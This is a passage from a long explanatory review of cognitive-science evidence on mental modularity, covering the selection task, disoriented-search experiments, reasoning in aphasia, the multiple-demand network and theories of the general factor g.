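| Patient R.B. | 83 | 85 |
| Patient B.G. | 100 | 100 |
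| Comparison group | 69.8 | 71.0 |

R.M. did 31.1 percentage points better on precautions than on contracts. In the comparison group the average difference was 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 11.5, so R.M.'s gap was 2.6 standard deviations above average. R.B. and B.G. had extensive damage in overlapping areas but no such gap, although R.B. had lost more tissue than R.M. The contracts that R.M. got wrong were not the ones that other people found hardest. R.M.'s family says he does not realise when somebody is taking advantage of him.

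This is the best evidence in the debate over the selection task. It is very hard to explain if one procedure handles every requirement in the same way and nothing else affects the answer. Fodor's objection does not apply, because precautions and contracts are both requirements. But it is a single dissociation in one patient, and Stone and colleagues say that a patient with the opposite pattern would strengthen the case considerably. They suggest looking for one among people with damage to brain areas involved in anticipating pain or danger.

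According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prinz points out that poor reasoning about exchange comes with other social impairments, as it does in R.M. On a test of whether people notice that a character has unintentionally said something awkward or insulting, R.M. scored 80% and the other two patients scored 100%. He scored 82% at identifying words that refer to the mind, such as "know" and "imagine", while the others scored 97% and 96%. He made no mistakes identifying words for parts of the body.

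R.M. might therefore do badly on contracts because they require him to understand what people want and intend, which rules about masks and toxic chemicals do not. Ermer, Guerin and colleagues (2006), in *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, support this with brain imaging that found that reasoning about exchange engages areas involved in understanding other minds, while reasoning about precautions does not. Stone and colleagues reply that damage to either the orbitofrontal cortex or the amygdala can impair understanding of other minds, but only R.M., with damage affecting both, had trouble with cheaters. However, R.B. and B.G. did well on both the tests about minds and the contracts. To separate the two abilities, researchers would need a patient who fails the tests about minds but does well on the contracts.

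R.M.'s results therefore fit damage to a broad social mechanism, or to the social section of Samuels's library, at least as well as damage to a mechanism that only detects cheating. R.M. also performed normally on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs, one at a time, until they reach a set arrangement. So a person can be poor at reasoning about exchange and still plan several moves ahead, at least when the problem involves no other people.

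### Who solves the abstract version

The minority who solve the abstract version, with letters and numbers, tend to have high general intellectual ability, according to research by Keith Stanovich and Richard West that Ragni and colleagues cite. Dual-process theorists would expect this if the abstract version needs slow, effortful reasoning.

The ability is also less rare than the scores suggest. Teaching people logic or paying them for correct answers does little, according to Stone and colleagues. But in another version of the task, people choose repeatedly and see what was on the card after each choice. According to the abstract of the 2018 meta-analysis, reproduced in Khemlani's *50 years of the selection task* (2018), participants who got this feedback switched from examples that fit the rule to possible counterexamples. They learned to do with an abstract rule what most people do at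 once in the beer version, which they would not have learned if the mind could look for violations only when somebody might be cheating.

Ragni and colleagues explain abstract, everyday and deontic problems with a single process. A person with no insight into the task picks cards that the rule mentions. With partial insight, the person considers all four cards and may add the not-Q card to the first choice. With complete insight, the person picks only cards that could break the rule. The model has three adjustable numbers: how often people read the rule in both directions, and how often they reach each level of insight. It fitted the results more closely than the only other remaining model, which had four adjustable numbers.

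This shows that one general procedure can describe performance on every kind of rule. It does not explain the content effect, though, because the model's values were fitted separately to each kind of rule. A rule about beer gets a higher value for complete insight than a rule about letters, and nothing in the model explains the difference. Ragni and colleagues acknowledge that the number of such values in a model is "a measure of our ignorance".

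### What follows from content effects

The experiments give strong evidence against a reasoner that works only on the logical form of a sentence. Such a reasoner would do equally well on rules about beer and rules about letters, and would give the same answer whether a participant took the employee's side or the employer's. So if people do have a general reasoner, their knowledge and interests must shape what it does.

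That is a small concession, because a general processor with specialised knowledge of exchange would produce the same content effects as a specialised mechanism. Even Cosmides's mechanism has to be fairly general, since people exchange so many things. She predicts that it operates on costs and benefits whatever the goods are, which is why it can handle cassava and ostrich eggshells.

The task also tests only a small part of what a planner does. Participants choose which of four given facts to check, without having to think of an action or predict its consequences. The change of perspective comes closest to testing whether people can redirect their reasoning, and they do so easily. But both goals in that experiment were to avoid being cheated, so a mechanism with only that purpose could have served both.

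## Whether language joins information from different domains

Carruthers proposes that sentences join the outputs of specialised mechanisms. Experiments on how people find hidden objects bear directly on this proposal, because a mechanism for places may take no account of colours.

In *The cognitive functions of language*, Carruthers claims that when an adult joins information from different domains, the thought that joins it is itself a sentence. The sentence may be unconscious, with grammatical structure but no imagined sound. This disputed claim goes further than the accepted point that people learn through language, as they must to acquire the concept of an electron. Carruthers presents his claim as a fact about how human minds happen to work, not as a logical truth, so evidence could refute it.

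### A room with one blue wall

The main evidence comes from disoriented animals and people. In 1986 the psychologist Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them and put them back. The walls differed in brightness, and the corners had their own patterns and smells, but the rats often searched the corner diagonally opposite the correct one. These two corners have the same shape, since both have a long wall on the same side. The rats relied on the shape of the box and ignored the other clues, although rats use colours and smells in other tasks.

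The psychologists Hermer and Spelke (1996), in *Modularity and development*, gave people a similar problem in a white room of about four feet by six. They tested 16 students and 16 toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. Each participant saw someone hide an object in one corner. The students then turned round at least ten times with their eyes closed, while a parent lifted and turned each toddler. Everybody did this both in the plain room and with a blue cloth covering one of the short walls. These are the places they searched first on three trials in each room:

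| First searches, out of 48 | Correct corner | Opposite corner | Other two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, white room | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Adults, one blue wall | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Toddlers, white room | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Toddlers, one blue wall | 15 | 25 | 8 |

Nothing in the white room distinguished the correct corner from the opposite one, so the even split between them shows that people had lost their bearings. The blue wall helped adults tell the two corners apart but did not help the toddlers at all. The toddlers were paying attention, because they noticed which walls were longer even though the long walls were only about one and a half times the length of the short ones. Another group of toddlers first played with a toy truck and a toy bear, which then served as landmarks in the room, but they did not use those either.

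Hermer and Spelke infer that toddlers and rats regain their sense of direction with an encapsulated mechanism that uses only the shape of their surroundings. Such a mechanism would make sense in nature, where snow and new plants change how a place looks but seldom change the shape of the terrain.

The adults seem to have the same mechanism without knowing it. Hermer and Spelke asked 12 of them how they had decided where to look. All 12 mentioned the colour of the blue wall, but only one spontaneously mentioned the shape of the white room, and one more did so after further questions. Many thought they had searched the white room at random, although the adults as a group had gone to the two matching corners 47 times out of 48.

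Language may allow adults to use the colour as well. Hermer, who later published as Hermer-Vazquez, found that children aged five to seven were better at finding an object to the left or right of a coloured wall if they produced phrases such as "left of the orange one". Their success did not depend on age, non-verbal IQ, verbal working memory or vocabulary size. But the correlation with language could arise if the two abilities matured at about the same time.

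### Searching while talking

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, tested the link more directly by occupying adults' language with another task. Sixteen students repeated newspaper articles aloud, word by word, as they heard them. Meanwhile, they watched somebody hide keys in the room with the blue wall, turned round with their eyes closed, and pointed to where they thought the keys were. They divided their choices between the correct corner and the opposite one, much as the toddlers had. Once they stopped talking, they usually chose the correct corner. Talking reduced their use of the room's shape by only about 2%.

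Repeating speech takes up attention as well as language. To separate the two effects, Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had another 16 students clap back a rhythm that changed every eight beats. These students did worse than when they only had to search, but they still favoured the correct corner, and more strongly than students who were repeating speech.

For this comparison to work, copying the rhythm has to be at least as distracting as repeating the speech. To check this, fifteen more students, in groups of five, looked for an L among Ts on a screen while repeating speech or copying a rhythm. Those copying rhythms were slightly slower and made slightly more mistakes, but the differences were not statistically significant. With groups this small, the test could have missed a real difference. Nobody searched without a distraction, so there was also no baseline for measuring how much either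 task interfered.

People could notice and remember the blue wall while repeating speech. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues hid a sticker directly behind either the blue wall or the white wall facing it, then moved both walls out of the room while the participant's eyes were closed. Eleven of 12 participants chose the correct wall while still repeating speech. In another version, the object was in a box to the left or right of one of these walls. Participants repeating speech tended to pick the correct side but picked the blue and white walls equally often, so they were not using colour and side together.

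Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues also estimated how much performance would fall if talking affected each kind of information separately. Talking had reduced the use of shape by 2% and the use of colour by at most 8%, which together would account for a fall of about 10%. The actual fall was much larger, so they concluded that language joins the two kinds of information.

Fodor had argued that language cannot extend thought in this way, because a child who learns what "left of the blue wall" means must already be able to think it. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues answer that the child can learn "left" with the help of one system and "blue" with the help of another, then use grammar to combine the words, even if no earlier system could represent the combination. This is a good answer about learning, but it does not fully explain searching. Somebody who has the phrase "left of the blue wall" must still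 find the corner it describes by checking both colour and position against what they see.

### Clearer instructions and a different distraction

The shadowing experiments, in which people repeat speech, have not held up well. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, noticed that the original experimenter had told participants only that they would see something happening and should try to notice it. Ratliff and Newcombe gave 19 students the same vague instructions. They told another 19 that they would have to find a hidden object, and gave them one practice trial with the blue wall and no talking.

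They also doubted that clapping was the right comparison, since it requires little spatial thinking. Another 16 students, given the vague instructions, pictured a block letter such as F and went round its corners in their heads, saying "yes" or "no" to whether each corner was, for example, at the very top or bottom. The table gives the average number of correct choices in four searches with the blue wall. Someone who used only the shape of the room would average about two.

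| Second task and instructions | While doing the second task | With no second task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating speech, vague instructions | 2.68 | 3.32 |
| Repeating speech, explicit instructions | 3.48 | 3.74 |
| Picturing letters, vague instructions | 2.06 | 3.56 |

Talking made people worse at the task when the instructions were vague, but they still used the blue wall more often than chance would predict. With explicit instructions and practice, talking no longer had a statistically significant effect. If people could combine colour and position only by means of a sentence, knowing the task should not have removed the problem. Practice might have helped them choose a strategy in advance, but they still had to apply it to a newly hidden object while talking.

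The letter task interfered more than talking did, which is hard to explain if talking interferes by occupying language. The letter task also required spoken answers, but saying "yes" and "no" is much easier than repeating a newspaper article. The letter task probably disrupted spatial thinking instead. The experiments in *Spatial reorientation* (2007) support this explanation. Repeating speech did not stop people from using features other than shape, but a task that required keeping track of changing spatial directions impaired their search.

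### Toddlers in larger rooms, and animals

Toddlers can also succeed without much language if the room is bigger. Ratliff and Newcombe describe a study by Amy Learmonth, Nora Newcombe and Janellen Huttenlocher in which children of 17 to 24 months used landmarks as well as shape to search a room with four times the floor area.

Carruthers suggested that room size affects four-year-olds' performance because children in a larger room have to walk to a corner, which gives them more time and more reason to think. Those who succeed may have almost enough language to join the two kinds of information, and the extra time lets them do it. This could be true of some four-year-olds, but it is much less plausible for children under two, since Hermer-Vazquez's own work found that children began using "left" and "right" in this way at about six.

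Animal studies provide a simpler explanation. In *Dissecting the Geometric Module*, researchers trained chicks to find food in a rectangular room with one blue wall, then moved the blue to an adjacent wall. In a large room, the chicks went to the corner on the correct side of the blue wall. In a small room, they used the lengths of the walls instead. Room size may also affect which cue toddlers rely on, and language need not be involved.

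Ratliff and Newcombe list experiments in which pigeons, fish and monkeys, like chicks, combined landmarks with shape. Hermer-Vazquez and two other colleagues suggested in 2001 that these animals succeed because researchers usually train them at length. That might explain how the animals learned to combine the two, but even on this explanation, an animal without language can do it.

Carruthers replies that the animals may never join the two kinds of information. A monkey could turn towards the landmark first and then use the shape of the room to choose a corner, so each step would need only one kind. He suggests that forest animals evolved to look for landmarks first because the geometry of a forest is too complicated to be much use by itself, whereas rats evolved in open country and rely on its shape.

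This reply is reasonable, but it weakens his own evidence. If a monkey can find the food in two steps, a student could do the same, so the students' success doesn't show that they combined colour and position in a single thought. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues acknowledge that people could follow a rule such as "look for blue and then turn left", though they think people rarely do so spontaneously. Talking may make it harder to think of such a rule in an unfamiliar situation, which would explain why explicit instructions and a practice trial removed most of the difficulty.

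### Numbers learned in one language

Carruthers also cites experiments on arithmetic by Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin. They taught Russian-English bilingual students new facts and calculations, some in each language, and then tested them in both. The students retrieved exact numbers more effectively in the language they had learned them in. The language of the test made no difference for approximate numbers or for facts that did not involve numbers.

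This suggests that people store some exact numerical facts as words, as they may do with multiplication tables. But retrieving a fact is different from combining information about two subjects, and a system that calculates without language could still use stored phrases. Researchers can test whether people need language to reason by studying those who have lost it.

### Reasoning without grammar

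Damage to the brain's language areas can cause aphasia, an impairment in producing or understanding language. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues predicted that people with language impairments might be less flexible and perform more like children and other animals. Carruthers himself describes a man, studied by the neuroscientist Rosemary Varley, who could not produce or understand sentences and retained little language except nouns. He still drove, managed the family's finances, and passed tests of reasoning about causes and other people's false beliefs.

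Carruthers concludes that much of adult thought can survive the loss of language once language has supplied the mind with information. That is compatible with his hypothesis if each of the man's achievements depended on one specialised system, or on the simple planner that Carruthers thinks can work without language. Managing money seems harder to explain this way because it involves both numbers and people's needs, but nobody measured how well the man did it or examined what reasoning he used.

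Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested abstract reasoning more systematically, both in healthy adults and in two patients with profound aphasia. They used three kinds of problem:

- In rule induction, participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. They had to guess the rule and apply it to new lists. Some rules changed the numbers, for instance by adding 2 to each, and others rearranged the list or removed repeats.
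- In syllogisms, participants judged whether a conclusion followed. An easy problem was that if the block is large then it is not yellow, and it is large, so it is not yellow. A harder one began with the same rule and concluded that a yellow block is not large. Half of the problems used invented words.
- In matrix problems, participants worked out the relation between geometric patterns in order to find the odd one out. The patients had to choose a missing pattern instead.

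The 29 healthy adults all had brain imaging, but not all of them did every task. Kean and colleagues first located each person's language network, the areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words. They then compared a demanding version of each task with an easier one. In the easier version of rule induction, participants applied a rule they already knew. The table shows how much more the network responded to the demanding version, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the network responded equally to both versions.

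| Comparison | Extra response in the language network | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and lists of invented words | 1.55 | less than 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule and applying a known one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard and easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard and easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Finding a rule had a small effect that was probably not due to chance, but even then the network responded no more strongly than when people read invented words. The other two differences could easily be due to chance.

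The syllogism result shows that harder deduction places no extra demand on the language network, but it does not show that deduction makes no use of language. The network responded strongly to both easy and hard syllogisms, as expected, since people had to read them. Subtracting one response from the other removes whatever the two conditions share. The difference would therefore be close to zero even if people represented both kinds of syllogism in sentences and the harder ones needed more work only elsewhere in the brain.

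The patients provide stronger evidence, because they could hardly have relied on language. One had had a stroke and the other a subdural empyema, an infection beneath the brain's outer covering. Both had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had trouble working out who did what in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", so they were probably not reasoning with unconscious sentences that they could not say aloud.

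One patient, S.A., solved 19 of 25 number rules, and the other, G.S., solved 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 people. On the matrix problems they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they could also convey the rules they found by gesture or sketch. For example, G.S. drew a diagram for a rule that inserts each number's position in the list after the number.

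In the healthy adults, rule induction and matrix problems engaged the multiple-demand network. Harder syllogisms increased activity in a separate set of frontal and parietal areas, but not in that network.

Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients are very few. They needed people with almost no usable grammar, who are rare, because patients with milder aphasia might reason with the language they have left. Two clear cases are enough to show that a person can solve these problems without working grammar, but not how many people with aphasia could. The patients did not attempt the syllogisms, which they would have had to read, so the evidence about pure deduction comes only from imaging. This kind of imaging may miss very brief uses of language.

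Another limit is that all the participants were adults. S.A. and G.S. had used language normally until they lost it in their forties. They may have needed language as children to learn how to look for rules, even if they no longer needed it to find them. The study did not test this.

Kean and colleagues add that brain systems can be dissociated without being encapsulated. The language network has to exchange information constantly with the systems for knowledge and reasoning; otherwise people could not say what they think or learn from what they hear. The patients' results show that reasoning can continue when language fails, but they do not show that either system is closed to the other when both are working.

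### What is left of Carruthers's hypothesis

Carruthers originally claimed that all reasoning across domains, except practical reasoning, takes place in language. The patients are strong evidence against this. G.S.'s diagram, for instance, was for a rule about both a number's value and its place in a list, and other rules dealt with repetition or reversal. No obvious specialised domain includes all of these rules.

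He could reply that a module for numbers handles the lists, and that vision, which he thinks needs no help from language, handles the patterns. But if he has to assign each new kind of reasoning that survives aphasia to some module, the claim that only language combines information from different domains becomes very hard to test.

Kean and colleagues' results count less against Carruthers's later, narrower claim about the step just before planning, because none of their tasks asked people to combine, say, a belief about someone's feelings with a belief about a building. Researchers could test this claim by using pictures to show a patient like G.S. which guests have quarrelled and which rooms share a door, then asking the patient to put everyone in a suitable room. If the patient did as well as other people, even the narrower claim would be hard to defend. Kean and colleagues call for tasks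 with more context.

A weaker version of Carruthers's account of cycles of inner speech could also be right, in which a silent sentence cues a thought without carrying it. Someone who says "left of the blue wall" to themselves may be directing their attention to the wall, or keeping a partial result in mind while other systems finish the task. Kean and colleagues accept that language may play this role, which they compare to that of digits and diagrams. On this version, talking aloud would make some tasks harder but not impossible, which is roughly what Ratliff and Newcombe found. People could also use a substitute for the sentence, such as a sketch.

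The weaker version, in which sentences only prompt the mind to combine information, is much easier to believe. But it no longer explains how modules could combine their information without a general reasoner, because something other than language has to do the combining. A general reasoner could do it, but so could several systems that each draw on a few kinds of information, or modules that share a common pool of information, as in Barrett's enzyme model.

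## Whether one brain network serves all hard problems

The two patients with aphasia whom Kean and colleagues tested in their 2026 study reasoned well without working grammar, so they must have relied on something other than language. The leading candidate is the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain that become more active in many kinds of difficult task. If all of a person's hard thinking took place in these regions, the mind would contain something close to a single general reasoner, with a known location in the brain.

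### Finding the network in one person's brain

The position of these regions varies from person to person, and some of them lie beside language regions. Averaging many brains would blur the two sets of regions, so researchers locate the network separately in each person. *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used a standard procedure for this. A person in a scanner watches four one-second flashes on a three-by-four grid. Each flash lights up one square in the easy version and two in the hard version, so the person has to remember four or eight locations. They then pick the set they saw from two options.

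The researchers start with 20 broad zones where most people's brains respond more to the hard version of a task than to the easy one. Within each zone, they select the tenth of the tissue that shows the largest difference in the person being studied. They use one run of the task to select the tissue and another to measure its response, because tissue chosen for a strong response would look responsive in the same data even if that response were partly due to chance.

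The same regions also respond more to the hard version of many other tasks. They are active when people do mental arithmetic, read computer code, find the rule behind a list of numbers or solve pattern puzzles.

The neuroscientist John Duncan, the network's best-known theorist, thinks it mainly breaks complex tasks into parts. On his account, the network assembles the information needed for the current step, such as the free hours in a calendar, then replaces it with what the next step needs, such as the shops near the office. Wentworth similarly describes search as breaking a problem into subproblems.

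In 2017 Duncan and three colleagues tested the idea with pattern puzzles that are trivial for anyone who considers one feature at a time. People with low fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge) still did badly. They improved greatly when the layout separated the features, so dividing the puzzle had been the hard part. But the puzzles showed all the features on the page, whereas someone who has to house thirteen guests must first work out what the subproblems are.

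Another finding suggests that the current task determines what the network represents. *The Role of the Multiple-Demand System in Fluid Intelligence and Selective Attention*, a 2024 Cambridge thesis, describes brain scans of 30 adults who attended to the left or right of a display and to either the colour or the shape of objects. Activity patterns in the network reflected only the information relevant to the current task. This is what one would expect if a change of goal can redirect the network, although every task in the experiment involved judging something visible.

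### What damage does to fluid intelligence

A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so studies of brain damage are a better test. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 adults with long-standing injuries to limited areas of the brain. They measured current fluid intelligence with timed puzzles about shapes and letters. They used each patient's age and reading test score to estimate what the patient would have scored on the puzzles before the injury, based on how these measures related to puzzle scores in 33 healthy people.

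They then measured how much of each injury fell within the network. Using brain scans of 63 healthy people doing the grid task, they calculated the proportion of people who had a clear response in each tiny cube of brain. They added up the proportions for the cubes that an injury had destroyed to get its weighted damage. An injury that destroys three cubes with proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 has a weighted damage of 0.9 cubes, although the actual damage is three. They made a similar map of the language network from scans of 220 people reading sentences and lists of invented words.

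The table shows how weighted damage correlated with patients' scores. A negative number means that more damage went with worse performance.

| Measure and patients | Multiple-demand damage | Language damage |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence, all 80 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Change in fluid intelligence, 44 with frontal damage | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| Change in fluid intelligence, 46 with left-sided damage | −0.27 | 0.15 |
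| Verbal fluency, 79 | 0.17 | −0.28 |

In the verbal fluency test, people produce as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. Woolgar and colleagues first removed the part of this score that fluid intelligence could explain. Damage to the language network then predicted poor fluency but not a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence but not poor fluency.

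The effect is modest. Damage to the network accounted for about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence the 80 patients had lost (the square of the correlation, −0.304). The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it may have missed a link between severe language damage and reasoning. The two patients in the 2026 study partly fill this gap.

The neuropsychologist Lisa Cipolotti and her colleagues dispute that the whole network is necessary. In 2023 they published a study of 227 patients who had taken Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. They concluded that performance depends on a fairly localised network in the right frontal lobe. The same group extended the claim to two new tests in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025).

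In the analogy test, people chose which of two sets of coloured numbers followed the same rule as a third set. For example, one number might differ from the others in size in one set and in colour in the other. The deduction test asked whether a conclusion followed from two statements. Some of its problems left the matter open. If Ann is taller than Bob and Ann is taller than Carl, it does not follow that Bob is taller than Carl. The average percentages correct were:

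| Test | Healthy people | Left frontal damage | Right frontal damage | Damage further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 79 | 73 | 63 | 77 |
| All deductions | 83 | 76 | 68 | 79 |
| Deductions with no definite answer | 76 | 66 | 48 | 71 |

Patients with right frontal damage did significantly worse than those with left frontal damage on analogies and on deductions with no definite answer, though not on deduction as a whole. Patients whose damage was further back, in the parietal, temporal or occipital lobes, did about as well as healthy people. Mole and colleagues take this as evidence against Duncan's theory, which gives the parietal lobes an important role. They also mapped the damage in detail and found that areas at the back of the brain contributed very little.

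The Raven's results in the two studies are not independent, because 116 of the 181 patients who took that test in the 2025 study had also been in the earlier one. The new patients showed the same pattern, but in small groups. Those with right frontal damage (14 patients) averaged 5.6 correct answers, and those with left frontal damage (10 patients) averaged 7.3.

Mole and colleagues' results count against the claim that reasoning needs the parietal and left-sided parts of the multiple-demand network as well as its right frontal part. This conclusion is uncertain, because every patient had damage on only one side, and the matching region on the other side may have compensated. The results also do not show that the network is irrelevant to reasoning, since part of it lies in the right frontal lobe.

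Differences in scoring might also explain some of the disagreement. Woolgar and colleagues used timed puzzles, whereas Mole and colleagues measured the percentage of correct answers on their new tests. The Cambridge thesis describes six patients with parietal damage who remained accurate on a test of attention, although some of them were both slow to respond and slightly weak at prioritising relevant information. If parietal damage mainly slows people down, it could lower a timed score without affecting accuracy. Researchers could check this by giving the same patients the same puzzles with and without a time limit.

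The thesis also analysed 174 patients, using a network that closely matches the multiple-demand one. Damage to this network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence even after allowing for damage to other networks. But the analysis could not separate this effect from that of total injury size, so large injuries may impair reasoning partly because they disrupt many things at once. In Mole and colleagues' sample, by contrast, injury size was unrelated to reasoning scores.

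Mole and colleagues suggest that analogies and open-ended deductions both require people to keep several unfamiliar relations in mind at once. If the right frontal network holds these relations in mind, it does only one part of reasoning. Two other tests of mental control depended on the left frontal lobe instead. In one, people had to produce words beginning with S. In the other, the Stroop test, they had to name the ink colour of printed words while ignoring what the words said.

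Everyday tasks resemble planning more than any of these tests do. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* reports how patients did on three such tasks. One was a version of the Hotel task, in which people divide limited time among several jobs involved in running a hotel. Another required switching tasks after long delays, and the third asked for decisions in imagined real-life situations. Patients had substantial difficulties with all three, but neither a loss of fluid intelligence nor the amount of damage to the multiple-demand network explained them. The difficulties followed injuries in many parts of the brain, and doing badly on one task did not strongly predict doing badly on another.

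After a brain injury, a person's score on pattern puzzles is therefore a poor guide to how well they will run a hotel. This counts against the view that one network does all the planning, but it doesn't refute it. A complex task also needs memory, perception and knowledge of people, and an intact planning network would plan badly if these sources of information were damaged. The researchers favour an explanation of this kind.

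### Reasoning outside the network

Difficulty alone is not enough to engage the network more strongly. In the 2026 study, people were slower and less accurate on the harder syllogisms, but these engaged the network no more than the easier ones did.

In October 2025 Kean and others posted a preprint, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, about a set of frontal areas that may handle some hard problems. These areas respond during deduction, induction (finding a general rule from examples), pattern puzzles, and multiplication and division. The preprint distinguishes them from the multiple-demand network and from the networks for language, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

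A year earlier, the same group had presented a poster, *Deduction and Induction Dissociate in the Human Brain*, which seems to conflict with the idea that a single network handles both. The two findings are compatible if the frontal areas are involved in both kinds of reasoning and the multiple-demand network is involved only in induction. Finding a rule would then use at least two networks. Solving pattern puzzles would too, so a low score on a test of fluid intelligence could reflect a weakness in either network.

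The preprint also suggests that the abstract-reasoning network may be an adaptation found only in humans. Scans of people can't establish this without comparisons with other species and some reason to think that natural selection, not schooling, produced the network. Schooling is a possible explanation because people learn skills such as long division at school.

Predicting what objects will do involves further areas. Kean and colleagues showed 40 people videos of unstable towers of yellow and blue blocks. They asked either which side of the floor more blocks would land on or whether the tower had more yellow or more blue blocks. The question about falling produced extra activity in 19 zones, mostly frontal and parietal. The videos were the same and the two questions were equally hard, so neither the images nor the difficulty explains this activity.

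The multiple-demand network responded only slightly more to the question about falling than to the one about colour. But most of the physical-reasoning areas also responded more when people had to remember eight squares instead of four, so the two systems overlap, though their detailed patterns of activity differ. Some of the 19 zones may also not be specific to physics, since in an earlier study only the upper frontal and parietal ones responded more to physical than to social judgements about moving dots.

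Thinking about people and thinking about places also involve different brain areas. Deen and Freiwald (2022), in *Parallel systems for social and spatial reasoning within the cortical apex*, scanned people as they reasoned about and remembered people, places and objects they knew. Some areas responded more strongly to people and others to places, and the two sets ran in parallel across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. This seems to support separate reasoners, but the tasks involved memory as well as reasoning, so the areas might instead store knowledge about people and places that a general processor uses, as in Samuels's library model.

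### A module for form or a general reasoner

The abstract-reasoning network is hard to classify. If it processes the form of a problem, it may handle any subject that people can put into that form. Barrett and Kurzban would still call it a module, because it needs input of a certain form. It would be both functionally specialised and input-unrestricted, so it would be a general reasoner in the subjects it can handle but not in the kinds of thinking it can do.

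Alternatively, the network may handle only problems that people treat as abstract. The experiments with the Wason task showed that people approach a rule about drinking differently from a rule about letters. Researchers could scan people while they solve problems of the same form about numbers, falling blocks and broken promises. The network would be general if it did the inference in all three cases. If the physical and social areas did the inference for blocks and promises instead, abstract problems would be just another domain with its own specialized network.

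Computer programming provides some evidence that reasoning mechanisms can handle new subjects. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, found that understanding code and reasoning about logic draw on some of the same frontal and parietal areas. Programming, like reading, is too recent for us to have evolved a mechanism for it, so an older or more general one must have adapted. Defenders of massive modularity can accept this, but a mechanism that can handle code, logic and any formal system people invent later is hard to describe as restricted to one subject.

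Participants in these experiments judge a conclusion, find a rule or predict where blocks will fall. The experimenter has already decided what counts as a good answer, and no one has to make a plan. Even a fully general network for abstract form would show only that one process handles many subjects, not that it can find a way to reach almost any goal.

### Fodor's expectation about the brain

Fodor thought that global processes would be hard to study scientifically, and he expected to find no brain areas specially suited to central thought. He was wrong about the second point, because damage to some areas impairs reasoning more than damage to others. Duncan's and Cipolotti's groups disagree about which areas matter, but they agree that brain tissue isn't interchangeable.

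Still, the multiple-demand network fits Fodor's view better than a separate mechanism for every subject would. The same tissue is used for doing arithmetic, remembering squares and searching for rules, and what it represents depends on the task. Fodor's claim that thought is open could also still be true, because it doesn't depend on what he expected of the brain.

### Why mental tests correlate

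The remaining argument for a single mechanism comes from the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. This tendency holds even for tests as different as defining words and imagining objects from another angle. Factor analysis, a statistical method that summarises many correlations with a few underlying quantities, extracts a general factor called *g* from these test results. In large and varied sets of tests, *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

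One explanation is that *g* measures a general ability that people use in every test. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, object that this confuses a fact about a population with a fact about a mind. Mathematically, a general factor must appear whenever all the correlations between tests are positive. It also exists only if people differ from one another. If only one person were alive, that person could still think, but there would be no differences for *g* to summarise.

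In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, which vary equally from person to person, and that a score on a test is the sum of the processes it uses. Each test draws on 60 of them at random. A second test will on average include 60% of the first test's 60 processes, so the two share 36. Their correlation is the variation they share divided by the variation in each test:

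36 / 60 = 0.6

With ten such tests, every pair would correlate at about 0.6, and the strongest dimension in the scores would account for (1 + 9 × 0.6) / 10, or 64%, of the variation. That is more than *g* accounts for in real tests. Yet the chance that all ten tests use any particular process is 0.6^10, or about 0.006, so out of 100 processes, fewer than one on average would be used in every test.

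Statistics alone cannot distinguish Thomson's model from one with a real general ability. But the model leaves the processes unspecified, and purely random sampling doesn't explain why vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading than with finding one's way.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory partly repairs both weaknesses. It distinguishes specialised processes, such as verbal and spatial ones, from executive processes, which direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. On this theory, all tests correlate because many of them need executive processes, although no single process is necessary for every item on every test. Similar tests correlate more because only tests of the same kind also share specialised processes.

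Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, set out the theory as an equation for the probability that a person answers an item correctly. In simpler notation, it is:

P(correct) = ∏ 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

S is calculated separately for each kind of process the item needs, and ∏ means that the results are multiplied. For each kind, S is the sum of a(θ − b) over its processes, where θ is the person's level on a process, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak performers.

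Suppose an item needs two spatial and two executive processes, with a = 1 and b = 0. Someone who scores +1 on one spatial process and −1 on the other has a spatial S of 0, which gives a probability of 0.5 for the spatial part, so the stronger process makes up for the weaker one. Someone who scores +1 on both spatial processes and −1 on both executive ones gets 0.88 for the spatial part and 0.12 for the executive part, and the product is only about 0.1. The weak executive processes act as a bottleneck that strong spatial processes can't make up for.

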